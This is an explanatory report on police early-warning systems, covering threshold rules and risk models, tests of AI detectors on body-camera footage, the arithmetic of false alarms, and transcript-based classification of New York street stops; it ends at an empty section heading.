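# Early-warning systems for police conduct built from body-camera footage and other recorded data

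## What an early-warning system is and how recordings changed it

An early-warning system for police is software that uses records of officers' work to identify those who may need attention before serious harm occurs. Police departments usually call it an early intervention system. It counts certain events for each officer, such as uses of force, complaints from the public, car chases and crashes. It compares the count with a set limit or feeds it into a statistical model, and when an officer passes the limit, it sends a supervisor a notice, called a flag. People then decide what to do. In *Responding to the Problem Police Officer*, the criminologists Walker, Alpert and Kenney (2000) explained that the system is "early" because the department acts on signs that do not yet justify formal discipline, and that it "warns" by offering the officer counselling or training.

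Early-warning systems rest on the idea that a few officers account for much of the trouble in a police force. In 1991 the Christopher Commission, which investigated the Los Angeles police after officers beat the motorist Rodney King, found 44 officers with extremely high rates of complaints and noted that they were easy to identify from the department's own records. Journalists elsewhere found departments where 2% of officers drew half of all complaints. If harm is that concentrated, a department could prevent much of it by finding those officers in time. However, complaints and force reports do not prove misconduct. Worden, McLean and colleagues (2018) point out in *Police Early Intervention Systems* that skilled officers sometimes have to use force, and that officers who do the job properly will still draw some complaints.

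### One officer's year

Hale is an invented officer in a department that flags anyone with three uses of force in any 12 months. When Worden and colleagues surveyed US agencies in 2014, 24 of the 243 with a working system used exactly this limit for non-lethal force, more than used any other setting.

In February Hale wrestles a man to the ground during an arrest and writes a force report. A lieutenant approves it as within policy, and the software adds one to Hale's count. In May the department moves Hale to the night shift in its busiest district. In June Hale uses pepper spray outside a bar and reports it, which brings the count to two. In July a driver complains that Hale swore at her. The complaint goes into a separate count with its own limit, and nothing happens. In August Hale shoves a teenager against a wall, finds nothing in his pockets and lets him go. Hale writes no report, and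 the boy doesn't complain because he doubts that anyone would believe him, so the count stays at two. In October a shoplifter fights back, and Hale punches him and reports it, which brings the count to three.

The next morning Hale's sergeant finds an alert. The sergeant reads the three reports, looks at Hale's shifts and arrests, and then must choose whether to close the flag with a note, talk to Hale, or ask for training or counselling. The following February the first event drops out of the 12-month window and the count falls back to two, regardless of what anyone has done in the meantime.

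Nearly two-thirds of the agencies in the 2014 survey had this kind of second look, and the officer's immediate supervisor was most likely to carry it out. Many flags lead to no further action. In Denver, officers reached the department's limits 232 times over almost three years from 2009. A review board of managers, supervisors, officers, union officials and one citizen decided that 118 of those cases needed no action, and it asked for a formal improvement plan in only two. In Los Angeles, the system produced 748 alerts in four months, and 70% closed with no action. Worden and colleagues suggest that the rules may have been crude and flagged many good officers, or that the reviewers may have been protecting their colleagues. The counts alone cannot settle the matter.

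### From shared knowledge to threshold rules and models

Herman Goldstein, a scholar of policing, wrote in 1977 that supervisors, colleagues and local residents all knew who the problem officers were, but that departments did little about them. Several departments set up formal early-warning programmes in the 1970s, but Walker, Alpert and Kenney (2001), in *Early Warning Systems*, found none that had survived. In 1981 the US Commission on Civil Rights recommended that every police department create an early-warning system.

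The stronger push came from the federal government. In 1997 the US Department of Justice finished its first investigation of a whole police department for a pattern of abuses, in Pittsburgh, and required the city to adopt an early-warning system. The requirement was part of a consent decree, a court-enforced agreement to reform that an independent monitor usually oversees. Later decrees often included the same requirement. Russek and Fitzpatrick (2021) note in *Early Intervention Systems* that the decree and its monitor often dictate the system's design and which kinds of conduct count as risky, so a department under a decree may have little say over what it builds.

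In 1999, 27% of respondents to a national survey of police agencies serving more than 50,000 people had an early-warning system. By 2016, about 80% of local and regional departments with 500 or more officers had one, but only 12.4% of all US law enforcement agencies did, according to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Early Intervention Systems* (2021). Some agencies have reported systems they did not have. Worden and colleagues wrote only to agencies that had reported a system in 2007, and 31 of the 274 that replied had none. Twelve of the 31 said their earlier answer was a mistake, and four said they had never put the system into practice.

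Most systems apply rules like the one that flagged Hale, which researchers call time-and-numbers rules. These flag an officer who has a set number of events within a set number of months. No research establishes what the numbers should be, and they vary between agencies. In the 2014 survey, 51 agencies set the limit for complaints from the public at three in 12 months, and eight set it at three in three months. Only the 12-month rule would flag an officer with complaints in January, May and October.

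Some departments adjust for an officer's workload by comparing uses of force with arrests, or the officer with others on the same shift. One department that Worden and colleagues studied flags an officer who uses force at least once for every five arrests over six months, or at three times the shift's average rate. If Hale made 60 arrests that year, three uses of force would be one for every 20 arrests, well below the first threshold.

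Most recently, early-warning systems have moved from rules to statistical models, which learn from past records what tends to come before a bad outcome and give each officer a risk score, an estimate of how likely that outcome is in a set period. Chicago Booth Review's *Machine learning can improve police departments' early-intervention systems* (2021) reports that researchers published one such model, built with the Charlotte-Mecklenburg police, in 2017, and that Chicago launched its own in 2020. A model can identify an officer who is just under the limit for every rule, whom the rules would miss.

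### The terms used to judge a system

A few terms come up whenever someone asks whether such a system works.

A **sustained complaint** is one that an investigation found proven and against policy. If the investigator of the July complaint hears Hale swear at the driver on the video, and department policy forbids it, the investigator sustains the complaint. With no recording and two conflicting accounts, the complaint will probably fail, even if Hale did swear. Most early-warning systems also count unsustained complaints, partly because they are meant to identify problems that discipline cannot address.

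**Exposure** is the amount and kind of work in which an event could have happened. Moving to the night shift in a busy district raised Hale's exposure. An officer at a desk has almost none, so three uses of force by that officer would mean something different from three by Hale.

Suppose a department has 1,000 officers, 100 of whom will receive a sustained complaint in the next two years. The **base rate**, the share of the whole group that has the outcome, is 10%. If the system flags 50 officers and 20 of them go on to have a sustained complaint, its **precision**, the share of flagged cases that are correct, is 20 out of 50, or 40%. Its **recall**, the share of true cases that it flags, is 20 out of 100, or 20%. The other 30 flagged officers are **false positives**, cases flagged wrongly.

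Whether 40% precision is good depends on the base rate. Fifty officers chosen at random would include about five who will have a sustained complaint, so the system finds four times as many as chance would. It also misses 80 of the 100 officers who will have one. The same terms apply to software that searches video. If it marks 50 clips as foot chases and 40 of them are, its precision is 80%.

False positives are harder to count among officers than among clips, because anyone can rewatch a clip to check whether it was flagged correctly. If a flagged officer gets help and then has two years without problems, the flag may have been wrong or the help may have worked, and nobody can know how those years would have gone without the help.

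### What reports leave out

Hale's August encounter never reached the system. A system that counts reports misses any incident that no one writes down, and the reports come mainly from the officer who used force and the person it was used on. The officer has a reason to keep quiet, and the other person may be afraid to complain or may expect nothing to come of it. Walker and colleagues warned in 2001 that official complaint figures suffer from underreporting.

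Mary Fan, a law professor at the University of Washington, proposed a way round this in *Smarter Early Intervention Systems for Police in an Era of Pervasive Recording* (2018). She argued that existing systems relied on reported events and on simple limits chosen by intuition, and that departments should add video from body-worn cameras and bystanders' phones. Body-worn cameras, which record sound and video from an officer's uniform, had spread quickly after a police officer shot Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014. Most departments required officers to switch them on for a wide range of stops, searches and calls. A camera on Hale's chest in August would have recorded the shove whether or not anyone reported it.

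In a companion article, *Body Cameras, Big Data, and Police Accountability*, Fan suggested that software could use recorded data to find officers whose language turns rude early in an encounter, or who use force too soon, even where people are too frightened or mistrustful to complain. Fan also thought that automated selection would be more objective than a supervisor's choice, and so would protect officers from a sergeant with a grudge. That holds only if the software makes its mistakes evenly across officers. In 2018, most of this software was still in development.

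Fan collected and coded 213 body-camera policies to see whether departments could use the video to monitor and evaluate officers. Many did not address the question and others disagreed, but Fan concluded that a majority left room for this use. The companion article gives a more detailed and more mixed picture of a different sample, 59 big-city policies as of December 2016. Twenty-two required supervisors to watch a sample of recordings regularly, mostly to check that officers were using the cameras properly. Eleven barred supervisors from searching recordings for violations, which is hard to reconcile with a program that scans every video for rough language. Unions had bargained for many of these limits. In Oklahoma City, the police union feared that supervisors would go on "a fishing expedition", so it took the camera policy to arbitration and won a rewrite.

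Deletion causes a less obvious problem. Of the same 59 policies, 58% kept recordings without evidentiary value for six months or less, and Miami-Dade's policy placed any encounter that ended without an arrest or a citation in that category. Under such a rule, the department would erase the August video of Hale and the teenager by the following February. A system that looks back over 12 months would have to extract its counts soon after each shift, before the recordings are deleted.

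Police also now have more video than anyone can watch. In 2015 the online archive of the biggest supplier, now called Axon, held a little over one petabyte (a million gigabytes). It now holds more than 100 petabytes, over 5,000 years of video, according to the Policing Project's *Rethinking Response Part Two*. Supervisors mostly watch footage after an arrest or some other incident, and random audits cover a few videos a month. Several companies now sell software that transcribes speech, searches the transcript for profanity, threats or interruptions, and marks the clips for a supervisor. This is close to what Fan proposed. R Street's *The Past, Present, and Future of Police Body Cameras* (2025) reports that such software can process hundreds of hours of video in seconds, but that figure doesn't measure its accuracy.

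### Three uses of a flag

A flag can send a reviewer to a piece of footage, lead to an offer of help, or lead to punishment. The harm from a mistake differs greatly among these uses. If software marks the wrong clip, a reviewer loses a few minutes. If it wrongly picks out an officer for help, the sergeant loses an hour or so and the officer may feel singled out. A wrong punishment can end a career. Precision of 40% would be good enough for choosing which videos to watch but indefensible as a ground for discipline, since three in five of the officers punished would not have had the predicted outcome.

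Most writers on these systems want to keep help for officers separate from punishment. Russek and Fitzpatrick argue that a department cannot simply fire or punish an officer over a flag, because a flag is an estimate of what may happen later and discipline is for something that has already happened.

In practice, the line between supporting officers and investigating them can blur. London's Metropolitan Police ran a pilot with the American data company Palantir that combined internal records, including sickness, absence and overtime. In April 2026 the force described it as a way both to support officers and to find misconduct. In one week of using this and other technology, the force began assessing 98 officers for misconduct over abuse of the shift-rostering system and sent prevention notices to about 500 more. Those cases concerned things officers had allegedly done, not predictions. Still,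 an officer whose sick days prompt a welfare call has reason to wonder who else is looking at those records. The Police Federation, which represents rank-and-file officers, called the tool "automated suspicion" (OECD, *Metropolitan Police Use Palantir AI to Flag Officer Misconduct Raises Rights Concerns*, 2026). By June the London Assembly (2026) was citing press reports that the mayor had blocked a £50 million contract with Palantir.

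An early-warning system can get an officer help before repeated problems lead to a disciplinary record. It can also stigmatize an officer for working in a hard district, or lead to a string of petty charges. A draft New York camera policy gave chewing gum and taking off a hat as examples of what officers feared supervisors would pick up on video. Chicago dropped an early system after two years because officers found it unfair and the questioning hostile. Officers' fears for their careers may be exaggerated, at least in some places. In the departments that Walker and colleagues studied, flagged officers were slightly more likely than others to be promoted. The researchers found this disturbing because it might mean that departments reward the aggressive style that draws flags.

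Members of the public stand to gain the most from a system that works, especially people like the teenager in August, whom it could protect without asking them to complain. But cameras also record inside homes and catch bystanders who never dealt with the police, and the Policing Project wants clear rules that stop departments from using these accountability tools for surveillance. If officers avoid flags by doing less, some residents would welcome fewer stops, but others would wait longer for help.

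An early-warning system helps a chief learn about officers across a large force and, as the police chiefs' association IACP (2018) stresses, notice exemplary work as well as trouble. Some chiefs have worried that lawyers suing the department would subpoena the database, but Walker and colleagues report that several experts think a system is more likely to protect a department from the charge of "deliberate indifference", the legal standard for ignoring a known danger. That protection presumably depends on someone acting on the flags, which takes staff. In the 1990s, New Orleans had a full-time analyst on its system and two more employees who spent part of their time typing in data. If a chief bought the software and left the alerts unread, they would give a plaintiff dated evidence that the department had been warned.

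## Detecting foot chases, force and drawn weapons in recordings

Hale's shove in August never entered the count because Hale never reported it. The idea of using cameras to record such incidents automatically is older than Fan's articles. In *Video Analysis for Body-worn Cameras in Law Enforcement*, a white paper that grew out of a meeting between computer-vision experts and police, Corso, Alahi and colleagues (2015) pointed out that officers largely supplied the data on their own uses of force and foot chases. They suggested that body-worn cameras could collect this data automatically and reveal warning signs such as repeated premature force. They thought software that detects simple events, such as fires and crowds, was about two years away, and that searching many officers' video for trends in behaviour was about ten years away.

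Eleven years later, the published tests support a narrower use, in which detectors move the footage most worth watching towards the top of a reviewer's list. On the evidence so far, no detector is accurate enough to add events to an officer's count without a person checking each one.

### From a recording to a list of events

An early-warning system needs a list of events, each with an officer, a time and a type. To make this list, software usually cuts each recording into short windows, from a fifth of a second to a minute long depending on the system, and converts each window into numbers that summarise the picture, movement or sound. A classifier, a model trained on hand-labelled windows, then gives each window a label such as "routine" or "foot pursuit", usually with a confidence score. Finally, the software joins neighbouring windows that share a label, so that a 40-second chase is recorded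 as one event instead of four. Some newer systems do most of this with a single large model that processes frames and sound together and generates a description of what happened and when.

The designers' choices at each step change how many incidents the software counts. Software that analyzes recordings in one-minute windows can miss a two-second shove, while a window of a fifth of a second is too short to distinguish a chase from a jog to the car. If the designers lower the confidence score required to accept a label, the software finds more real chases but also raises more false alarms.

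Software can also easily attribute an event to the wrong officer. A camera on an officer's chest films mostly other people and often misses the officer's own hands. If Hale and a colleague hold a man down and only the colleague punches him, Hale's camera probably has the better view of the punch. Software that attributes everything on a recording to the camera's wearer would then add the punch to Hale's count.

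Police video is also hard for software to analyze, and the rarity of important events matters at least as much as the picture quality. Corso and colleagues described shaky pictures, cameras pointing at the ground, several people talking at once and loud noise drowning out speech. According to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), long stretches of routine activity separate the key events in any video filmed from the wearer's viewpoint, and in police footage the consequential events are rare and visibility is poor.

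### Sensors on holsters

A department can detect a drawn weapon without relying on video by putting a sensor on the holster. Axon's *Signal Sensor User Guide* (2026) describes a device that attaches to a holster and turns on nearby Axon cameras when the officer draws the firearm. Departments can also attach it to pouches for handcuffs, pepper spray or a baton. The brochure for Motorola Solutions' *Holster Aware* describes a similar sensor that starts the officer's camera when the weapon leaves the holster.

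Both companies sell these sensors as a way to start a recording, so a department that wanted to count drawn weapons would have to count activations. Axon's guide shows how that count could be wrong. The sensor detects only that the gun has left the holster, not whether the officer pointed it at someone or handed it to the armourer. For routine handling, an officer can mute the sensor by holding a button for about five seconds, then has 30 seconds, or up to 90 if the department allows it, to draw without starting a camera. An officer could also do this to keep a draw out of the record, though there may not be time in an emergency.

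The holster sensor can also make errors unrelated to the officer's actions. A magnet in a loudspeaker or camera mount can trigger it, loose screws can make it inconsistent, and it needs recalibrating whenever someone moves it to another holster. If a department turns off the option that ties a sensor to its owner's camera, a single draw starts every Axon camera within 30 feet. Four officers at the same door would then have four recordings of one drawn gun, and a count that didn't correct for this would record a draw for each officer.

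No independent accuracy test of either product seems to be public. A buyer could run one cheaply. Officers would draw their weapons a known number of times in training, with and without the mute mode, and the department would compare the total with the log. It would then compare the log for a month of real shifts with the draws a person counted in the video.

Corso and colleagues also recommended building a motion sensor and GPS into every camera. These would probably detect running more reliably than software can from shaky video. But they would not detect a shove or a punch, so for an event like Hale's in August, a system has only the video and audio.

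### Movement between frames

Movement is the simplest thing to extract from video. Software compares each frame with the next and estimates how far and in which direction each part of the picture has shifted, which researchers call optical flow. Walls, roads and parked cars stand still, so the flow mostly reflects how the officer is moving. When an officer walks forward, the whole picture shifts, but in a moving car only the view through the windscreen does.

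Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-Supervised First-Person Activity Recognition in Body-Worn Video*, tried this on 100 videos from the Los Angeles police, a little over 15 hours of footage. They cut the footage into 274,443 segments of a fifth of a second. For each segment, they divided the picture into a grid of 16 by 9 regions and measured how much of the movement in each region went in each of eight directions. This produced up to 1,152 numbers per segment, which they compressed to 50. They supplied the correct labels for 10% of the segments, and the program labeled the rest by giving similar segments the same label. They left out the content of the picture because movement data alone does not identify anyone.

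The program labelled 88% of the segments correctly, but the officers were standing still in 63% of the footage and sitting in a parked car in another 17%. They were running in only 0.33% of it, about three minutes out of 15 hours. The program detected 53% of the running (recall), and 76% of the segments it labelled as running were correct (precision).

Even these figures probably overstate how well the software would perform in practice. The 10% of segments with labels came from the same videos as the other 90%, and each fifth of a second of video looks much like the one before it. A department would use the software on recordings with no labels. Running is also a poor proxy for chasing, since officers also run towards a colleague in trouble or an injured child.

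### How a model can be 88% accurate and miss every chase

Srbinovska, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Timelines of Police Encounters in Body-Worn Camera Footage*, combined movement with image content. Their work is part of OpenBWC, a collaboration between the Rochester Institute of Technology, the police department of Rochester, New York, and criminologists at the University at Albany. They cut 15 videos, about 2.2 hours of footage, into ten-second windows and labelled 428 of the windows by hand.

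Each window received one label for its setting, such as indoors or inside a patrol car, and one for its activity. The annotators labelled 346 windows as routine, 53 as high activity (strong but irregular movement) and 24 as foot pursuit (sustained fast forward movement in a steady direction). They could not judge the activity in the other five. Under this definition, they could label a window as foot pursuit without seeing anyone run away.

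The team represented the images using CLIP, a model trained on captioned images that turns similar images into similar sets of numbers. They pooled the results from 5 to 20 frames in each window and reduced the optical flow to 12 numbers to represent movement. They then trained classifiers on the image features, with and without the movement features, and tested them on videos not used in training.

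The best activity model labelled 88.33% of the test windows correctly, yet not one of the runs detected a single foot pursuit.

The two results are compatible because 81% of the labelled windows were routine, so a program that always answered "routine" would be right on 81% of them. Srbinovska and colleagues therefore recommend macro-F1 instead. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, and it is high only if both are high. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 for each kind of activity, so 24 windows of foot pursuit count as much as 346 routine ones. The best activity model had a macro-F1 of 0.45. The best models for identifying the setting scored 0.75, presumably because a car interior or a hallway looks the same for minutes at a time.

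Twenty-four pursuit windows are very few to learn from, and the team had to divide them between training and testing. The pursuits were also short, typically a single ten-second window. Darkness may have hidden others. None of the 82 windows that were too dark, blurred or obstructed to show the setting was labeled a pursuit, but about a third were labeled high-activity, and a chase through an unlit yard could easily have been given that label instead. The human annotators agreed only moderately on pursuits when they went through the windows a second time.

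The same method might work with thousands of labelled chases, but the result shows that overall accuracy is nearly worthless as a measure for rare events. A department choosing a product should ask for precision and recall on each kind of event it wants to count, measured on its own footage.

### General video models on police footage

Large general-purpose models may not need labelled police video, because they have already learned from huge amounts of other material. *EgoPolice* (Gonzalez Saez-Diez, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested how well that learning carries over to public recordings of real encounters, in which people had marked, second by second, the actions that matter to researchers who study police behaviour. According to Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage*, the dataset has 185 hours of footage from departments in Illinois, California,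 Texas and the District of Columbia, and 33 students noted whether an officer ran, handcuffed someone, drew a weapon or gave medical help in clips of one second, ten seconds and one minute.

The team then tested 12 models. On one-minute clips, accuracy ranged from 11% to about 77%. Some actions were harder to identify than others, and even strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the label "Weapon Out". A pistol held at arm's length in the dark appears as a few blurred pixels, and much of the video used to train models is staged and well lit.

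Chung, a doctoral student and co-first author of the paper, thinks even 95% accuracy would not be enough for police use. Gonzalez Saez-Diez says that if the system fails in one case in 20, people will question every result. Lower accuracy could be enough for software that only suggests clips to watch.

The models the Princeton team names, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, date from 2025 or earlier, so its figures are for an older generation. The team did not test any of the specialised products that police departments already buy.

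In *From Weapons to Events*, Mustafa and Husain (2026) tested models released in 2026 on UKBWV-27, a set they assembled from 27 British body-camera recordings that police forces or news outlets had already published. The recordings total 118 minutes. They drew up a list of 16 event types, including Taser use, handcuffing and restraint, and foot chases. Each model had to transcribe the speech in a recording and list the events, giving the type, the start and end times, and who did what to whom. GPT-5 then fitted each model's output to the common list of types but could not add or remove events.

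A reported event counted as correct if its type matched the human label and the two time intervals overlapped for at least 30% of the total time they covered together. If an arrest lasted ten seconds and the model placed a ten-second arrest five seconds late, the overlap would be five seconds out of 15, or 33%, which just passes. Mustafa and Husain also used another AI model to judge whether the footage supported each reported event, and compared its verdicts with those of human annotators on a sample of 100 events.

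| System | Event F1 (out of 100) | Reported events the footage does not support | Utterances given to the wrong speaker | Event F1 amid shouting or crowd noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and Husain's own system | 63.1 | 13.6% | 27.7% | 49.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.6 | 14.2% | 30.8% | 44.9 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 52.0 | 21.7% | 36.2% | 38.2 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 49.7 | 29.5% | 47.6% | 37.8 |

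Even the best system reported an event that the footage did not support about one time in seven. The worst did so nearly three times in ten, and it is the only general-purpose model of the three that a department can run on its own computers, without sending footage to an outside company. The speaker errors matter for any count of what officers say, since a suspect's threat could be attributed to an officer, or the reverse.

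The systems did worst in conditions that are common when police use force. On recordings full of shouting or crowd noise, every system's event score fell by about 12 to 16 points. Scores were also lower on recordings longer than five minutes than on those shorter than two. Processing took between 24 and 39 seconds per minute of footage, or roughly 25 to 40 minutes per hour, which is far slower than the hundreds of hours in seconds that R Street reported.

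Mustafa and Husain call UKBWV-27 a pilot and warn against reading it as an estimate of how well such systems would work in service. The recordings come mostly from news outlets, which publish severe and unusual incidents and often edit them, so routine encounters are scarce. Some of the footage, or news coverage of it, may have been in the models' training data, which would inflate their scores. Two other AI models drafted the event labels before people corrected them, and people correcting a draft tend to overlook what it leaves out. The noisy group has only three recordings, and the researchers ran each system only once.

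The judge agreed with the human annotators on 96 of the 100 sampled events. It accepted one of the 25 that the humans had rejected, but with so few cases the true rate of such errors could be as high as one in five.

Only two of the 27 recordings contain a foot chase and only four contain Taser use. Mustafa and Husain do not break the results down by type of event, so their figures don't show how often a 2026 model finds a chase. They also don't show whether models have improved since the EgoPolice test, because the two teams used different footage and measures.

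### Putting footage in order, and describing it

A detector that is too unreliable to count events may still save a reviewer time. In *OmniEye*, Keita, Srbinovska and colleagues (2026) built a system on that principle, again with the Rochester police. One open model, Gemma 4 12B, processes the picture and sound of each 30-second window together and can run on a single computer inside the department. It transcribes the speech, describes the scene, notes details such as whether someone has drawn a weapon, scores how unusual the window is, and labels it "Boring", "Could be interesting" or "Must absolutely watch". Processing picture and sound together lets the model detect mismatches, such as a calm picture with shouting in the background, that separate picture and sound detectors would miss.

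The team processed 993 recordings, sampled from more than 90,000. Two trained annotators then labelled the same 500 windows without seeing the system's output. One judged 278 windows worth reviewing and the other only 59. Their agreement was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.171, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

However, almost all the disagreement was over windows that only the less strict annotator chose. Of the 59 windows that the stricter annotator chose, the other also chose 56. They seem to have ranked the footage similarly but used different thresholds. An informal session with police reviewers suggests why. Reviewers thinking about tactics grouped the same recordings differently from those thinking about procedure, and Keita and colleagues thought both were right.

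The system's ranking held up fairly well against this shifting standard. The more generous annotator labeled 18% of all windows high priority, but 60% of the 25 windows that the system scored as most unusual, which is 3.3 times the rate expected by chance. By the stricter annotator's labels, a reviewer watching in random order would find something worth reviewing about once every 8.5 windows, compared with once every 1.7 in the "Must absolutely watch" group, which held only 15 of the 500 windows.

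The system would be dangerous to use as a filter, because a reviewer who skipped everything marked "Boring" would miss 42 of the 90 windows that the more generous annotator rated high priority. The team tested only the categories and the ranking, so the accuracy of the drawn-weapon field is unknown, though that field would be the most useful for an early-warning system.

*BodyCam-VQA* (Gupta, Alex and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes descriptions of police video. Several of the researchers work at Axon. They used 359 one-minute clips of high-action footage from 40 videos published by Chicago's police oversight agency. A model first summarises each clip. The system then generates questions about what the summary may have missed, has the model answer them using the video, and writes a final caption from the answers. In one clip of a chase that ended with a Taser, the extra questions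 revealed that other officers were present, which the first summary had omitted.

In the main results, human checkers found 86% to 91% of the statements in the captions accurate. According to two AI judges, the best version mentioned only 64% of the important events in a clip on average, and a plain summary without the extra questions mentioned at most 51%. For a system that counts events, omissions matter as much as false statements, because a shift with a missed use of force looks the same as a shift with none. The captions also contained the attribution error described earlier. One described the officer wearing the camera as using a flashlight that other officers were holding.

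### What small error rates do to an officer's count

A hypothetical department has 1,000 officers who each make 100 recordings a month, 100,000 in all. Five hundred of them contain a foot chase, a base rate of 0.5%. The department buys a detector that finds 90% of the chases and wrongly marks 2% of the other recordings. No published test on police video shows a detector this good at finding chases.

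Of the 100,000 recordings, 500 contain a chase, and the detector finds 450 of them. It also wrongly marks 2% of the other 99,500, or 1,990 recordings. Only 450 of the 2,440 recordings it marks contain a chase, a precision of about 18%. Most of its alarms are false because recordings without a chase outnumber those with one by 199 to 1.

For an officer with 100 recordings a month, this means an average of about two false chases a month, or 24 a year, while the detector finds five or six real ones a year. If the department used Hale's limit of three events in 12 months, nearly every officer would exceed it from false alarms alone.

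A higher limit would not solve the problem, because the number of false alarms per officer also varies by chance. If false alarms fall on officers at random, at an average of two a month each, about 5% of officers will have five or more in any given month. In this department, that is around 50 officers who appear to be chasing suspects every week, and the next month it would be a largely different 50. In practice, the errors would not be random. The same officers would keep getting them, perhaps because they patrol on bicycles or wear loose cameras that shake, which is worse because repeated errors look like a habit of the officer.

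Even a 2% false-alarm rate per recording is hard to achieve, because a typical recording in the Rochester study had about 50 ten-second windows, and a false alarm in any one of them marks the whole recording. To stay at 2%, the detector can wrongly mark only about one window in 2,500, if errors in different windows are independent. To reach 90% precision, the department would need a detector that wrongly marks no more than about one recording in 2,000.

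A second source of evidence helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose the department also checks each alarm against the camera's motion sensor, which confirms 90% of the alarms for real chases but only 5% of the false alarms. That leaves 405 real chases and about 100 false alarms, a precision of 80%, but the system now misses 95 of the original 500 chases. The gain would be smaller if both methods made the same mistakes, such as classifying an officer's sprint to a colleague as a chase.

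The other remedy is to have a person check each alarm. If each check takes a minute, the 2,440 alarms take about 41 hours a month, roughly one person's working week. The department then has 450 confirmed chases from 100,000 recordings, far too many for people to watch. The detector is therefore quite useful for choosing what to review, even though it would ruin an automatic count. The effect of the 50 missed chases on the record depends on whether they fall evenly across officers. The department can find that out only if people also check a random sample of the recordings that the detector did not flag.

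### Whether the force was justified

Even a detector that made none of these errors would list Hale's punch in October and shove in August as two uses of force. Hale punched a shoplifter who was fighting back, and shoved a teenager with empty pockets against a wall. To judge either act, a reviewer needs information that is mostly missing from the footage: what Hale had reason to believe at the time, what the other person had done before the camera was running, whether Hale had a safer choice, and what the law and the department's policy allow.

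Mustafa and Husain marked the recordings in UKBWV-27 in which someone later challenged the force at a court, a misconduct hearing or an inquest. They took this label from published accounts of each case and did not ask the models to predict it. Seven recordings contain handcuffing or physical restraint. The published accounts report a later challenge to the force in four of them and none in the other three. In two of those three, the person the officers restrained turned out to be the victim. Labelling restraint correctly in all seven would therefore not have shown which officers had acted wrongly, and even the record of formal challenges is an imperfect guide to that.

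Mustafa and Husain conclude that such output should not inform a review of force or a disciplinary finding without independent human and legal review. Gonzalez Saez-Diez similarly says of the EgoPolice work that a model may flag a fight or a gun, but deciding who is to blame is "a human problem, not a technical one."

A count of detected events can be useful if supervisors treat it only as a measure of how often something happened. An officer who draws a gun ten times as often as colleagues may be reckless or may face dangerous situations more often. The detector helps by finding the recordings so that someone can review them and determine the cause.

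## What transcripts of encounters can show

Video software will probably miss Hale's shove in August, but the camera also records sound. Hale might say "come over here", "put your hands on the wall" and "what you got on you?", and the teenager might reply that he has nothing. Those words suggest that Hale has detained the teenager, and software can search every recording a department makes for such words.

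*What Can AI Tell Us About NYPD Street Stops?*, by Voigt, Camp, Sutton and Eberhardt, a team affiliated with Stanford University, tests this approach in detail. Denerstein (2026), the federal court-appointed monitor of street stops by the New York police, filed the study in April. Its main model estimates from a transcript whether an encounter was a stop, meaning that officers detained someone who was not free to leave. The results support using transcripts to choose which recordings people should watch first. The team did not test whether an officer's words, added up over months, predict misconduct.

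### From sound to a probability

The first step is speech recognition, which turns the sound into text. The team used Axon's automatic transcripts and had professional transcribers correct 341 of them so it could count the errors. On average, the software made 31 errors for every 100 words spoken, counting words it changed, left out or added. It still often got common words right. The word "search" appeared in 93 of the corrected transcripts, and the software had transcribed it in 80 of those.

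The software must then work out who said what, a step called diarization, and this went much worse. The usual measure adds the time in which the software misses speech, detects speech that isn't there or credits the wrong speaker, and divides the total by the time people spoke. Zero is perfect, and Axon's transcripts averaged 0.71. The researchers called the speaker labels "largely unusable" and trained their own model to tell officers from civilians by their words. In 100 passages they checked by hand, 91% of the speech the model credited to officers came from officers, but the model found only 61% of what officers said. It also could not tell one officer from another.

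For most of its analyses, the team therefore ignored who was speaking. That is acceptable for identifying the kind of encounter, but an early-warning system has to distinguish the officer's words from everyone else's.

Better transcripts would probably improve accuracy, though it is hard to say by how much. The main model was right about 87.6% of the encounters with corrected transcripts and 81.2% of the rest. Some of that gap may arise because all the corrected transcripts came from the sample that retired judges had reviewed, while the rest included a second sample in which stops were harder to recognise. The team had hoped to correct most of the transcripts, but it could not agree with the police on how to protect the data outside Axon's system. The transcribers had to work inside that system, and many gave up. A department that commissions similar work would do well to agree on data protection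 before the work starts.

In the last step, a model learns from encounters that legal experts have already classified. The team trained a model on 80% of the transcripts and tested it on the other 20%, doing this five times with a different fifth held back each time, so that every transcript was scored by a model that had not been trained on it. The score is a probability, such as a 60% chance that the encounter was a stop. It is useful only if it is well calibrated, meaning that about 60% of the encounters scored at 60% really are stops. The team adjusted the scores to improve calibration, and the adjusted scores were slightly overconfident.

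### Models that people can inspect and models they can't

A word-and-phrase model treats a transcript as a collection of short sequences of words. The Stanford team kept the 5,000 most common sequences of one, two or three words. In training, the model gives each sequence a weight, positive if it is more common in stops and negative if it is more common in other encounters. To score a new transcript, the model adds up the weights of the sequences in it.

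A fine-tuned language model is first trained on a large amount of general text, then trained further on the labelled transcripts to adapt it to the task. It can treat "lemme see the bag" and "can I check in there" as similar requests even though they share no words. However, its score depends on millions of internal numbers, so nobody can simply read off which phrase raised it.

The team tried two models of each type on four tasks, and the simpler type did slightly better on all four. The team thinks larger sets of labelled transcripts might reverse this.

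| Task | Best word-and-phrase model | Best fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Tell stops from lesser encounters, where officers had labelled both correctly | 91.0% | 88.9% |
| Find undocumented stops among recordings that officers had labelled as lesser encounters | 72.9% | 72.2% |
| Tell stops from lesser encounters in all the data | 81.8% | 81.2% |
| Tell unconstitutional stops from constitutional ones | 71.6% | 70.2% |

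A reviewer can read the list of weights in a word-and-phrase model and object to it. Some entries in the New York model's list make obvious sense. "We stopped you" and "put your hands" pointed to a stop. "The reason" and "free to go" pointed to stops that officers had documented properly, while "you don't mind" and "you can check" pointed to undocumented ones.

Other entries could cause problems if a department scored officers this way. "Apartment" and "the park" counted towards classifying a stop as undocumented, so officers who patrol housing blocks might score higher because of where they work. "Explain to you" and offers of a contact card counted towards classifying a stop as unconstitutional, although explaining a stop is good practice. Perhaps officers explain themselves more when someone objects, but a department that ranked officers by this score would still be marking them down for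 explaining. A fine-tuned model might have learned the same associations, but they would be much harder to find.

### The encounters and the experts' labels

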